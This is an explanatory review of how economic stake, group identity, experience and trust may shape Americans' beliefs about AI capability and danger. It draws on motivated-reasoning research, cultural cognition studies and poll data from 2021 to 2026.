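# How economic self-interest and identity shape public beliefs about AI capability and danger

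## The beliefs to be explained and four explanations

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people used to think only humans could do, such as translating, writing prose and programming. Social scientists who study opinion about AI want to know why people with access to the same news disagree so widely about how capable the technology is and how much harm it will do. Two explanations are often suggested: people believe what suits them financially, or they believe what others in their group believe. Competing explanations include the possibility that people may have seen different things and drawn reasonable conclusions from them.

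American opinion in 2026 leaned towards worry about AI. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults in March, 80 percent were very or somewhat concerned about AI and 35 percent were very or somewhat excited about it. Those figures add up to more than 100, so some people were both. A single score for how someone feels about AI would hide that overlap and combine four things that need separate names.

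### Capability, danger, personal threat and regulation

Capability belief is what a person thinks AI can do now or will soon be able to do. The closest question in the March poll was about pace, and 51 percent of respondents said AI was moving faster than they had expected, 38 percent about as fast, and 8 percent not as fast. This is a rough measure of capability belief, because people who expected great progress and people who expected little would both answer "about as fast" if they thought their expectations had been met.

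Danger belief is how likely and how serious a person thinks harm from AI is. The harms range from job loss to human extinction, and a person can fear one without fearing the other. "Alarm" means high danger belief and "dismissal" means low danger belief, and neither word implies that the belief is mistaken. In a March poll by Quinnipiac University, 70 percent of respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. In the university's September poll of the same title, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The 73 percent figure doesn't measure how likely respondents think extinction is, because a person can reasonably be very concerned whether they put the chance at one in fifty or one in two.

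Personal threat is how likely a person thinks AI is to harm their own job or standing. In March, 30 percent of employed respondents worried that AI might make their jobs obsolete, and 69 percent did not. Yet 71 percent of white-collar workers and 73 percent of blue-collar workers expected fewer jobs overall. At least four in ten workers must therefore have expected fewer jobs overall without worrying about their own. Pew Research Center (2026) also asked separately about the effect on oneself and on society, and found that more people expected a negative effect than a positive one on each.

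Support for regulation is a preference rather than a belief about facts, and people with opposite beliefs about AI can share it. Dolores, an invented respondent, processes insurance claims at a hospital and is two years from retirement. She has watched a chatbot make up a billing code and thinks the whole field is overhyped, so her capability belief is low. But her danger belief is fairly high, because she expects managers to believe the hype, cut staff and let a faulty system reject sick people's claims. She feels almost no personal threat, since she expects to retire before any of this happens. She wants strict regulation because she thinks the product doesn't work. A researcher who asked only about regulation couldn't distinguish her from people who want it because they fear superhuman machines.

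Dolores is probably not unusual. In February, YouGov (2026) found that majorities of Americans had little trust in AI, thought companies were investing too much in it, and expected it to reduce the number of jobs. Thinking that companies overspend on AI is close to her position, though not quite the same as thinking AI is weak.

### Economic stake, group identity, learning and trust

Economic stake means what a person stands to gain or lose in money or employment from AI. It can shape beliefs without anyone being dishonest, because people with something at stake follow AI more closely, hear more from colleagues in the same position, and have more to lose if they judge wrongly. Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, point out that workers have often pushed for regulation to protect themselves from threats in the labour market.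 They showed people news about how technology would affect either routine jobs or white-collar jobs, and expected support for regulation to be strongest when the news concerned the reader's own kind of work. The average response was modest, but people who knew more about technology responded strongly to the news about AI, and in the expected way. This makes sense if people have to recognise a stake before it can influence them.

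An economic stake can push beliefs about AI's threat to jobs in either direction. Workers who can retrain, save money or campaign for legal protection have a reason to take the threat seriously, because alarm helps them guard against the loss. Workers who can do none of those things get only distress from alarm, so they have a motive to dismiss the threat. Ford (2026), in *Substance or Spectacle?*, describes economic models of this second reaction, in which people accept somewhat worse decisions in return for a more comfortable belief. If alarmed translators and dismissive translators both count as confirmation, economic stake explains nothing, so researchers need to state in advance which reaction they expect.

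Group identity could explain why people with no financial stake in AI hold firm views about it. One citizen's opinion of AI has practically no effect on what AI companies do or which laws pass, but it can affect how friends and colleagues treat that citizen. Kahan (2016) makes this argument about disputes such as climate change and gun control in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, and concludes that adopting the factual beliefs of one's group can be "perfectly rational" for the individual. The argument only works where a position already signals group membership. AI partly meets that condition. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether government had done too little to regulate AI, 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans said yes, so the parties differed widely even though a majority of each agreed.

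People may also disagree about AI because they have learned from different experiences. A programmer who watches AI write working code all day and a plumber who has seen it get a recipe wrong are both generalising sensibly from what they know. If differences in experience produce most of the disagreement, hands-on use (a person's own use of AI tools) should change beliefs, and disagreement should shrink as more people meet the same evidence. It is less clear whether use should raise or lower belief in AI's danger, because users see both a tool's power and its failures. Ford tests the possibilities on American workers. Learning from experience also doesn't guarantee true beliefs. *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation* (Druckman and McGrath, 2018) cites studies in which people became more convinced of climate change on unusually warm days, whatever their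 party. Similarly, someone who tried a free chatbot in 2023 and gave up on it learned something that was true then but may now be out of date.

General trust is the explanation least specific to AI. Almost nobody can inspect a model or audit a company's tests, so people judge claims about AI by what they think of whoever is making them. Their views of AI would then mostly reflect their existing views of technology, big companies and government. Polls have found widespread distrust. In September, 74 percent of Quinnipiac University's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Gallup (2026) found that 27 percent of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent a year earlier, and a CBS News poll found that most Americans doubted government policy would ensure appropriate use.

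Distrust of companies can make people think AI is less capable, because they suspect demonstrations are rigged, and more dangerous, because they expect companies to cut corners. Dolores holds roughly this view. Distrust of companies also gives people a reason to want regulation, while distrust of government gives them a reason to doubt that it will work. Both kinds of distrust may partly explain why 86 percent in the September poll supported making AI developers meet *independent* safety standards, even if this slowed development.

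### Motivated reasoning and identity-protective cognition

Explanations based on economic stake and group identity both need some process by which a wish can alter a belief. The standard account is psychologist Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), which defines motivation as any wish or preference about how a piece of reasoning turns out. This includes the wish to be accurate, which tends to make people think harder, and the wish to reach a particular conclusion. Most later writers use "motivated reasoning" only for cases involving the second kind of wish, in which people judge evidence more by whether its conclusion is welcome than by its quality.

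In Kunda's account, a person who prefers a conclusion searches memory for facts and rules that would support it, sometimes combining them into new beliefs. The person then adopts the conclusion if the resulting case seems good enough to persuade a neutral observer. The search is lopsided, but the person doesn't notice and keeps an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase Kunda takes from earlier psychologists. People who can't build a respectable case accept the unwelcome conclusion. In one study Kunda reviews, sports fans whose team had lost kept their faith in it only if the experimenter drew attention to a fluke that might have decided the game. By the same logic, a translator can dismiss an AI model that makes obvious mistakes more easily than one that doesn't.

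The clearest case of people dismissing a claim because of a personal stake is a study by Kunda, in which people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when it described the health risk as serious. Among men, heavy and light consumers did not differ. The men had presumably heard the same things about caffeine as the women, so differences in prior beliefs can't easily explain the result. An older study found smokers less persuaded than non-smokers by the US Surgeon General's report on smoking, but it had no comparison group without a personal stake, and the smokers may already have thought smoking was fairly safe.

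Identity-protective cognition is motivated reasoning that serves to keep a person's beliefs in line with their group's. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007) applied the idea to risk in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*, using a study of 1,800 people to try to explain why white men fear various risks less than women and minorities do. They argued that the pattern comes from white men with hierarchical and individualistic values, who become sceptical when told that an activity central to their identity is harmful.

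Kahan distinguishes identity protection from confirmation bias, the habit of judging new evidence by how well it fits what one already believes. The two usually have the same effect, since the group probably shaped the existing belief too. Their effects differ on unfamiliar subjects, where a person has no belief to confirm but may still sense which side the group would take. Kahan's experiments on nanotechnology made use of this difference.

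### One report, two readers

Suppose two people read the same report and come away further apart than they started. It is tempting to conclude that at least one of them is biased. The arithmetic of belief does not allow that inference. Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence, has a simple form in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

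The prior odds are the odds someone gave the hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds they should give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence by how many times as probable that evidence would be if the hypothesis were true than if it were false.

Suppose a translator of commercial contracts and an engineer who owns shares in AI companies both read that a panel of lawyers rated a new AI model's contract translations as good as those of professionals. The hypothesis is that AI will do most paid contract translation within three years. The translator starts with odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 20 percent. The engineer starts with odds of 2 to 1, or 67 percent.

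If both give the report a likelihood ratio of 3, the translator's odds rise to 3 to 4 (43 percent) and the engineer's to 6 to 1 (86 percent). Both have changed their beliefs a lot, but a pollster who asked for a yes or no would record the translator as a "no" before and after, and might decide that she had ignored the report.

Now suppose they disagree about how far to trust the company's reports. The translator remembers two earlier announcements whose claims failed on real contracts. She thinks the probability that the company would publish a glowing report is 90 percent if the hypothesis is true and 75 percent if it is false. That ratio of 1.2 leaves her at 23 percent. The engineer has worked with the company's testers and thinks they would rarely publish such a result without good grounds. His figures are 90 percent and 18 percent, a ratio of 5, and he ends at 91 percent. The gap between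 them grows from 47 points to 68. They can't both be right about the company, but neither has let what they want to be true affect the calculation.

Finally, suppose that the translator settles on 1.2 because she dreads the conclusion, and the engineer settles on 5 because it is good for his shares. This is motivated reasoning, and every number is the same as before. Druckman and McGrath call this the problem of observational equivalence, and argue that most evidence of motivated reasoning about climate change suffers from it. (Had the translator's fear pushed her towards alarm instead, she might have given the report a 5 as well and ended at 56 percent. Someone committed to the economic explanation could have claimed that result too.)

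Party adds to the difficulty because people tend to find sources credible when they share their values, and because partisans differ in their prior beliefs, as Bago points out in work on climate change. Kahan gives an imaginary example in which three Democrats and three Republicans read a study on the human causes of global warming. All six give the study a likelihood ratio of 3, but two of the Republicans have read it before and have already taken it into account, so their beliefs don't change. Before reading, two Democrats and one Republican think humans are probably responsible. Afterwards, three Democrats and one Republican do. The gap between the parties has doubled from one person to two, although nobody was biased.

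Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that switching the result often fails to solve this problem, because it changes more than the reader's motivation. If the same study from the same company had found the model poor, the result would also fit the translator's 20 percent prior better, so she could find it more believable without any bias. They raise the same objection to experiments with party cues (information that a party or its leader supports or opposes something), because readers also learn about the source from a cue.

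A cleaner test varies what people want but gives everyone the same information. Kunda reports one in which students watched a man get a perfect score on a sample of history questions. Students who expected to be his partner in a quiz rated his knowledge higher than those who expected to be his opponent.

Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, instead test for motivated reasoning by varying the order of information. Someone who follows Bayes' theorem should reach the same belief whatever order the facts come in, so if learning one's side early changes the final belief, motivation probably affected how the person interpreted the facts that followed. In their first experiment, people learned about party endorsements of American ballot propositions either before or after reading reasons for or against. The endorsements had a large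 effect on how people meant to vote, more than twice that of a favourable reason, but the order made no difference. In the second experiment, people were randomly assigned to argue for or against a proposition. Those arguing in favour were about 7 percent more likely to say they would vote for it when they learned their side after the facts, and nearly 12 percent more likely when they learned it before. Little and Nunnari speculate that activists and politicians are therefore more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters. If that also holds for AI, there is more reason to suspect motivated reasoning in the executives and campaigners who argue about it for a living than in the translator.

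The gap between expecting job losses in general and feeling safe oneself raises the same problem. Ford points out that workers who correctly judged themselves less exposed than average would give the same answers as workers engaged in wishful thinking, and that nobody has yet observed any worker's true risk.

### What each explanation predicts

These predictions compare people who are alike in other respects. Some of the predictions overlap. For example, a person who changes their mind after hearing from a party leader may be protecting an identity or trusting a source.

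| Explanation | Occupation | Party | Hands-on use | New information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economic stake | Large differences between people who stand to gain, to lose, or neither | Small | Matters if it shows users what they stand to gain or lose | Response depends on what the news means for the reader's own job or money |
| Group identity | Small, unless the occupation is itself an identity | Large once the parties take opposite sides | Small | Response depends on whether the conclusion suits the group |
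| Learning from experience | Differences follow what workers have seen AI do | Small, and shrinking as evidence spreads | Large, especially for capability belief | People who trust the source move in the same direction, from different starting points |
| General trust | Small | Only as large as the party gap in trust | Small, though trust may decide who tries AI at all | Response depends on who is speaking |

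### What polls, regressions, panels and experiments can show

A poll estimates how many people hold a belief at one moment. Quinnipiac University dialled random phone numbers in March and reported a margin of error of 3.3 points for all adults and 4.3 for the 800 with jobs. Such a poll can show that workers differ from one another, but not why. A regression on survey data compares people who are alike in everything the survey measured, such as age, income and industry, to see whether, for example, heavy AI users still differ from light users. It can't adjust for what the survey didn't measure, and it can't show whether use or belief came first, since a worker who already connects AI with their own job may use it more for that reason. A panel surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can show whether a change in use came before a change in belief, although a third event, such as a new employer,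 could have caused both. In a survey experiment, such as Heinrich and Witko's with news about jobs, researchers randomly give respondents different texts or questions, so any difference in answers beyond chance comes from what respondents were given. Whether a text changed answers by informing people or by giving them something to wish for depends on what else differed between the texts, and a response measured minutes after reading may not last.

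## Studies of climate change, nanotechnology and other disputed risks

Long before AI was a public issue, social scientists studied why people disagree about the dangers of nuclear power, guns and climate change. Researchers who study attitudes to AI have borrowed many of their ideas, especially cultural cognition, the theory that people's values about how society should be organised shape which risks they take seriously.

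### Measuring cultural values

The theory goes back to *Risk and Culture* (1982), in which the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people worry most about dangers that reflect badly on a way of life they dislike. *Navigating the Cultural Maze* (Borozdina, Tumlison and colleagues, 2024) details the underlying scheme, which sorts ways of life on two dimensions. "Group" is how far people see themselves as part of a collective, and "grid" is how little freedom they have to choose their own role. Hierarchy is high on both, individualism is low on both, egalitarianism is high only on group, and fatalism is high only on grid.

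Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues turned the scheme into two survey scales. The first runs from hierarchy to egalitarianism. Hierarchical people tend to agree that the country has gone too far in pushing equal rights, while egalitarians tend to agree that wealth should be more equally distributed. The second runs from individualism to communitarianism. Individualists tend to agree that government interferes too much in everyday life, while communitarians tend to agree that it sometimes needs to stop people from hurting themselves. One long version had 12 statements for the first scale and 18 for the second. Researchers add up each person's answers and usually divide people at the middle of each scale, which produces four types, such as "hierarchical individualist" and "egalitarian communitarian".

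According to the theory, individualists doubt warnings about technology and the environment because accepting them would justify restrictions on markets. Hierarchs doubt the warnings because they interpret them as attacks on the people in charge. Egalitarians and communitarians readily believe them because they already associate industry with inequality and selfishness.

The review *The Evolving Field of Risk Communication* notes critics' complaint that the theory never clearly defines culture and confuses it with values and political ideology. The sample statements show this overlap. Someone who thinks government interferes too much has nearly answered a question about regulation already, so it is unsurprising that individualists oppose regulation. The theory is more interesting when it predicts beliefs about facts, such as whether a chemical is poisonous.

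Values also leave most of the disagreement unexplained. Borozdina and colleagues surveyed 558 people in Arkansas and 1,374 in Seoul, using a rival set of questions with a separate scale for each of the four ways of life. Values together with age, gender, education and income accounted for about 13 percent of the variation in concern about the environment in Arkansas and 15 percent in Seoul. Unexpectedly, individualists and hierarchs in Seoul were more worried about the environment than other people. But the hierarchy scale was unreliable there. Its three statements, about obeying authority, doing as one is told and punishing rule-breakers, scored 0.68 in Arkansas and 0.36 in Seoul on a standard measure of how consistent the answers are with one another, where 1 is perfect. These results make it risky to assume that an American pattern of values and fears holds elsewhere, although one state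 and one city can't represent the West and the rest of the world.

### White men and nanotechnology

Researchers call white men's lower fear of various risks the "white male effect". Kahan's 2007 study traced the effect to hierarchical and individualistic white men, and it disappeared once the researchers accounted for them. These men made up less than a sixth of the population, according to Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project. Kahan argues that these findings count against the popular rival explanations. For example, if the effect arose because women are innately more protective, minority men should have been as relaxed as white men, but they were not.

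The 2007 study was a survey, so it can't show that values came before beliefs about risk. It also can't fully separate values from economic self-interest, because men who have prospered in commerce and industry have both material and cultural reasons to dislike regulation.

An experiment on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, is the closest precedent for a technology that most people don't yet understand. In *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008) surveyed about 1,850 American adults in December 2006. Over 80 percent of them had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. Around 1,500 read only a two-sentence definition. The other 350 or so also read a paragraph on possible benefits, such as faster computers and better treatments for disease, and a paragraph on possible risks, such as harm from breathing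 in particles. Everyone then rated the balance of risks and benefits from 1 (risks greatly outweigh benefits) to 4 (benefits greatly outweigh risks).

| Average score | Definition only | Definition and balanced text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |

The two types who should disagree most, according to the theory, had similar views without the text and different ones with it. The overall average hardly differed between the two conditions, so a pollster who looked only at averages would have missed this effect.

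The effect was small, though. With the text, the two types differed by about a quarter of a point on a four-point scale. When Kahan and colleagues compared all hierarchs with all egalitarians, the divergence passed only a lenient statistical test. Republicans and Democrats both averaged 2.66 without the text. With it, Republicans averaged 2.74 and Democrats 2.62, a difference small enough to be chance.

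The same survey gives reason not to treat the views of well-informed people as a forecast of what the public will think once it learns more. Among respondents who were given only a definition of nanotechnology, 81 percent of those already familiar with it thought the benefits outweighed the risks, against 47 percent of the unfamiliar. Some pollsters inferred that the public would warm to nanotechnology as it learned more, which *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), the published version of the experiment, calls the "familiarity hypothesis". But the familiar respondents were also less worried about mad cow disease, private gun ownership and gay marriage, and reading about nanotechnology can hardly have caused that. People who read up on a new technology are probably relaxed about risk to begin with. The same problem affects any comparison of how dangerous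 AI seems to people who use it and people who don't.

The text may have pushed people apart for reasons other than a wish for their own side to be right. Few participants can have had firm beliefs about nanotechnology, which makes ordinary confirmation bias a weaker explanation, but they did have beliefs about similar things. Someone who thinks most past scares about chemicals came to nothing has a reason to discount the paragraph on risks, while someone who thinks companies always oversell their products has a reason to discount the paragraph on benefits. These two readers would move in the directions that Kahan and colleagues observed even if neither cared which side was right.

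Kahan and Rejeski (2009), in *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication*, warned that nanotechnology was "poised to go down the same path" as nuclear power and genetically modified food, although they thought better communication could prevent it. No comparable conflict followed. Manufacturers put nanomaterials into sunscreen and sports equipment, and American politicians took little interest. Researchers can split opinion with two paragraphs of text, but such a split evidently needs something more to become a public dispute, perhaps politicians or campaigners who gain from prolonging it.

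### Knowledge and polarisation

In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy* (2012), Kahan, Peters and colleagues tested whether people disagree about the risks of climate change because they don't understand the science, in which case those who understand it best should agree. They surveyed 1,540 American adults, measuring their basic scientific knowledge and numeracy (skill in reasoning with numbers) and asking how much risk climate change posed. People who scored higher were very slightly less worried. The correlations were −0.05 for science literacy and −0.09 for numeracy, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one.

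Those tiny averages hid a division between two cultural groups. Hierarchical individualists were less worried the more they knew, while knowledgeable egalitarian communitarians were, if anything, more worried than the less knowledgeable ones, so the gap was widest between the best-informed people on each side. The Cultural Cognition Project attributed the division to people's interest in sharing the beliefs of those close to them, rather than to a lack of understanding.

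Knowledge could also widen the gap without motivated reasoning. Knowledgeable people read more, and if they mostly read sources from their own side, they will have collected more one-sided information. *The polarizing impact of numeracy, economic literacy, and science literacy*, a study of concern about immigration, found a similar pattern and presented motivated reasoning as only one possible explanation. A survey can't show which explanation is right, because it doesn't control what people read before they answered.

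Kahan, Dawson and colleagues therefore supplied the evidence themselves in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*. In spring 2013 they showed each of 1,111 American adults one of four small tables of invented results. One version described a trial of a skin cream. Yu and Opfer (2024) reproduce the numbers in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*. The last column here shows the calculation that participants had to do themselves.

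| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 223 ÷ 298 = 75% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 107 ÷ 128 = 84% |

The large number in the top left corner can mislead people in two ways. They may look only at the top row, where 223 users got better and 75 got worse, and conclude that the cream seems to work. But rashes often clear up on their own, so users have to be compared with people who went without the cream. People may also reach the same conclusion from the first column, where 223 users got better against 107 non-users, if they overlook that more than twice as many people used the cream as didn't. The right comparison is between the recovery rates, which were 75 percent for users and 84 percent for non-users, so people who used the cream were more likely to get worse.

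In a second version, the researchers swapped the two column headings, so the same numbers now suggested that the cream helped. The other two versions kept the numbers but replaced patients with cities. The rows separated cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns in public from those that hadn't, and the columns showed whether crime had fallen or risen. In one version the ban appeared to reduce crime, and in the other it appeared to increase it. Both shortcuts gave the wrong answer in all four versions.

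Fifty-nine percent of participants got the task wrong. Numeracy helped everyone on the skin cream question, which about three quarters of the most numerate tenth answered correctly. On the handgun ban question, it helped mainly when the correct answer was welcome. Highly numerate conservative Republicans were 21 percentage points more likely than less numerate ones to recognize that a ban had increased crime, but only 3 points more likely to recognize that it had reduced crime. Among liberal Democrats, the advantage was 32 points when the ban had reduced crime and 11 points when it had increased crime. The gap in accuracy between partisans who found the correct answer welcome and those who found it unwelcome was therefore larger among the highly numerate, at 45 points, than among the less numerate, at 25. Kahan argues that people accept a shortcut when it gives an answer they like and do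 the arithmetic when it gives one they dislike. In his view, less numerate people would like to do the same but can't manage the arithmetic.

The evidence for this was never strong, since the difference between the two gaps was 20 points, with a margin of error of 16. If it did hold generally, it would be a problem for debates about AI, because engineers and statisticians would be the least trustworthy people in them.

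Other teams have mostly failed to find this effect. The best of these tests, *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023), used the original numbers with 2,355 Americans and five topics, including gun control, health care and illegal immigration. The Cultural Cognition Project (2017) had hosted a guest post questioning whether one earlier failure was a proper replication. Kahan's side had also blamed some failures on unrepresentative samples, so Stagnaro and colleagues checked with one of the original authors that their panel was representative enough. Numerate people did better by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the answer suited their politics. On gun control the pattern leaned the other way, with a clear partisan bias among the less numerate half and almost none among the more numerate half.

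*Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2019) tested a version about immigration on 746 Western Europeans and also found no extra polarisation among the highly numerate. A few studies have supported Kahan's finding or produced mixed results, but the claim that skilled reasoners are generally more biased now looks doubtful.

The simpler claim, that people read data in a way that suits their side, has held up better. In Stagnaro and colleagues' experiment, participants were 9.3 points more likely to answer correctly when the answer fitted their political identity. But not every study has found this effect. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* reports a similar experiment with 1,114 Americans, in which Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on subjects such as masks, vaccines and lockdowns.

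It is unclear how much of the remaining effect is due to motivation. Druckman and McGrath, and Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, warn that prior beliefs could explain some of it. Numerate people may be better at finding fault with results that contradict their beliefs. Kahan's own data contain a hint that prior beliefs mattered. People of average politics were 26 percentage points more likely to get the right answer when the data showed that a handgun ban increased crime than when they showed that it reduced crime. Kahan and his co-authors attributed this difference to a widespread expectation that such a ban wouldn't work. Yu and Opfer found that numeracy increased bias when they grouped people by their prior attitude to gun control, but not when they grouped them by politics.

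Stagnaro and colleagues measured prior beliefs and adjusted for them, and the identity effect fell only from 9.3 points to 8.1. That is some evidence for identity-protective cognition, although one survey question can't capture everything a person has previously learned about gun control. People also seem to rely more on their existing beliefs when the answer takes effort to work out. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) gave British participants a similar table about Muslim prayer rooms and support for extremism, and the bias shrank substantially when the table included percentages.

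### What people stand to gain or lose

Kahan's studies treat values and party as the main influences on belief. David Sears and Carolyn Funk, who reviewed decades of American survey research at the start of the 1990s, found that self-interest usually predicts political opinion weakly. They defined self-interest narrowly, as the effect of a policy on the material wellbeing of a person or their family. Unemployed people were only slightly more supportive of government job guarantees than other people. White parents whose children might be bused to integrated schools were hardly more opposed to busing than other white people. Party, ideology and racial attitudes predicted opinion much better.

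Sears and Funk also found exceptions, in which the stakes were large, clear and fairly certain. When Californians voted in 1978 on a cap on property taxes, homeowners could work out roughly what they would save, and they supported it more than renters did. Smokers can also easily tell that they would pay a cigarette tax. Donald Green and Ann Elizabeth Gerken showed in 1989 that smokers opposed cigarette taxes and smoking restrictions much more than non-smokers with similar backgrounds and politics.

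These findings concern what people want the government to do. Studies of smokers help show whether a stake also changes what people think is true. In a 1985 survey analysed by the economist Kip Viscusi, Americans guessed on average that about 43 of every 100 smokers would get lung cancer because they smoked, while smokers guessed about 37. Both figures are well above the real risk, so smokers generally recognised that cigarettes are dangerous. But Neil Weinstein and colleagues found in 2005 that smokers tended to rate their own risk of lung cancer below that of the average smoker. Workers who expect AI to destroy jobs but not their own make a similar exception for themselves.

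Some smokers' beliefs also change with their behaviour. Omid Fotuhi and colleagues repeatedly surveyed smokers in Canada, the United States, Britain and Australia, and reported in 2013 that people who quit became less likely to endorse justifications for smoking, such as that it helps them concentrate or that many other things are just as dangerous. Those who relapsed returned to these justifications. A change in beliefs might have led people to quit, but new evidence in favour of smoking is a less plausible explanation for why beliefs changed back when people relapsed. The rebound was larger for beliefs about the benefits of smoking than for beliefs that played down the risks. This fits Kunda's view that people can believe what they want only when they can make a plausible case for it, because by then the case that smoking is safe was very weak.

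The evidence on fossil-fuel workers is thinner and harder to interpret. Endre Tvinnereim and Elisabeth Ivarsflaten found in 2016 that Norwegians who worked in the oil and gas industry were more opposed than other Norwegians to climate policies that would directly hurt it, but did not oppose climate policy across the board. Economic self-interest seems to work here as Sears and Funk describe, shaping views on the policies that would cost workers money. To study beliefs about climate change itself, Lianne Lefsrud and Renate Meyer surveyed 1,077 professional engineers and geoscientists in Alberta, where oil dominates the economy. Only 36 percent fell into the group that firmly believed humans were the main cause. Ignorance is a poor explanation, since the respondents were technically trained. But sceptics may be more willing to take jobs in the oil industry, and people who work in it hear sceptical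 arguments from colleagues and neighbours whose respect they want. Pay, learning and group identity could each contribute to scepticism among oil workers.

### How AI resembles these cases and differs from them

AI has several of the features that Kahan's theory needs. Large companies produce it, so alarm about it can serve as an argument for restraining business, and few people can check the technical evidence. Individualists should therefore be dismissive and egalitarians alarmed. But AI's possible harms are more varied than those of a power station or a pesticide. A hierarch who is unconcerned about pollution might dislike a machine that undermines teachers, priests and army officers, and an egalitarian might welcome one that gives poor people free legal advice. Surveys that include both these scales and questions about AI can test whether values divide people over AI in the expected way.

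Kahan and colleagues stress that beliefs about facts rarely become signs of group identity, and that Americans don't split along party lines over antibiotics or the radiation from mobile phones. Judging by the Annenberg poll on regulation, AI divides Americans by party more than antibiotics do but less than guns do.

For smoking and climate change, researchers can compare people's beliefs with a scientific consensus. No such consensus exists on the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, which informed people put anywhere from negligible to more likely than not. Disagreement among well-informed people about AI is therefore not in itself evidence that any of them is reasoning badly. People also have far more contact with AI than the participants in 2006 had with nanotechnology. Someone who has used a chatbot for a year has first-hand evidence, which should make their beliefs depend less on their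 values, at least about what the technology can do now.

The stakes in AI are large for many workers, but they are seldom clear or certain. A homeowner in 1978 could estimate the saving on a tax bill, but a programmer in 2026 can't be sure whether AI will double her salary or end her career. If Sears and Funk are right, economic stake should have only modest effects on opinions about AI in general, and larger effects on opinions about narrow proposals with obvious winners and losers, such as a rule that film studios must pay actors whose voices they copy. Its effects should also grow as layoffs or pay rises begin in particular occupations.

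People also have more to lose from being wrong about AI's abilities in their own line of work. Kahan's argument that identity-protective cognition can be rational depends on the assumption that a mistaken belief doesn't harm the person who holds it. That assumption holds for someone who is wrong about whether AI could wipe out humanity, but not for a translator who, to please her colleagues, dismisses AI's abilities and puts off retraining until her clients have left. People's beliefs about what AI can do in their own jobs should therefore depend more on evidence, and less on group loyalty, than their beliefs about what it might do to the world.

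## Opinion polls from 2021 to 2026

Pollsters ask most questions about AI only once, so comparable data over several years are rare, as Our World in Data points out. The best series comes from Pew Research Center, which has asked American adults every year since 2021 how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the results up to June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 people.

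| Feeling about AI in daily life | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More concerned than excited | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Both equally | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
| More excited than concerned | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |

Concern jumped between 2022 and 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out, and has hardly moved since. Pew used slightly different wording in 2021, defining "artificial intelligence computer programs" before asking about them, but that is unlikely to explain much of a 14-point jump. The lack of change after 2023 is more surprising, because over those three years AI became far more capable and the share of adults who use ChatGPT rose from 18 to 44 percent (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026).

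In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of adults who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026.

Gallup's polls are also among the few that track beliefs about AI capability over time. In 2023 and 2026, Gallup asked whether AI does various tasks better or worse than people. The share answering "worse" fell by seven percentage points for driving a car, six for financial advice and five for medical advice, and most of the shift was to "about the same" rather than "better". These changes are small for three years of rapid progress. Concern had already jumped by 2023, so many Americans evidently started worrying about AI well before they thought it could match a person.

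### Young adults and jobs

The national figure stayed flat, but the figures for individual age groups changed a lot. This table shows Pew's results on concern by age and the share of each age group who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years.

| Age | More concerned, 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
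| 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 39% | 55% | 61% | 73% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 47% | 51% | 66% | 74% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 56% | 47% | 69% | 72% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% | 59% | 58% | 63% |
| All adults | 37% | 52% | 51% | 52% | 64% | 71% |

In 2023 adults under 30 were the least worried group, 19 points below people over 65. By 2026 that gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the same period concern among people aged 50 to 64 fell by 12 points, which helps explain why the overall level of concern did not change.

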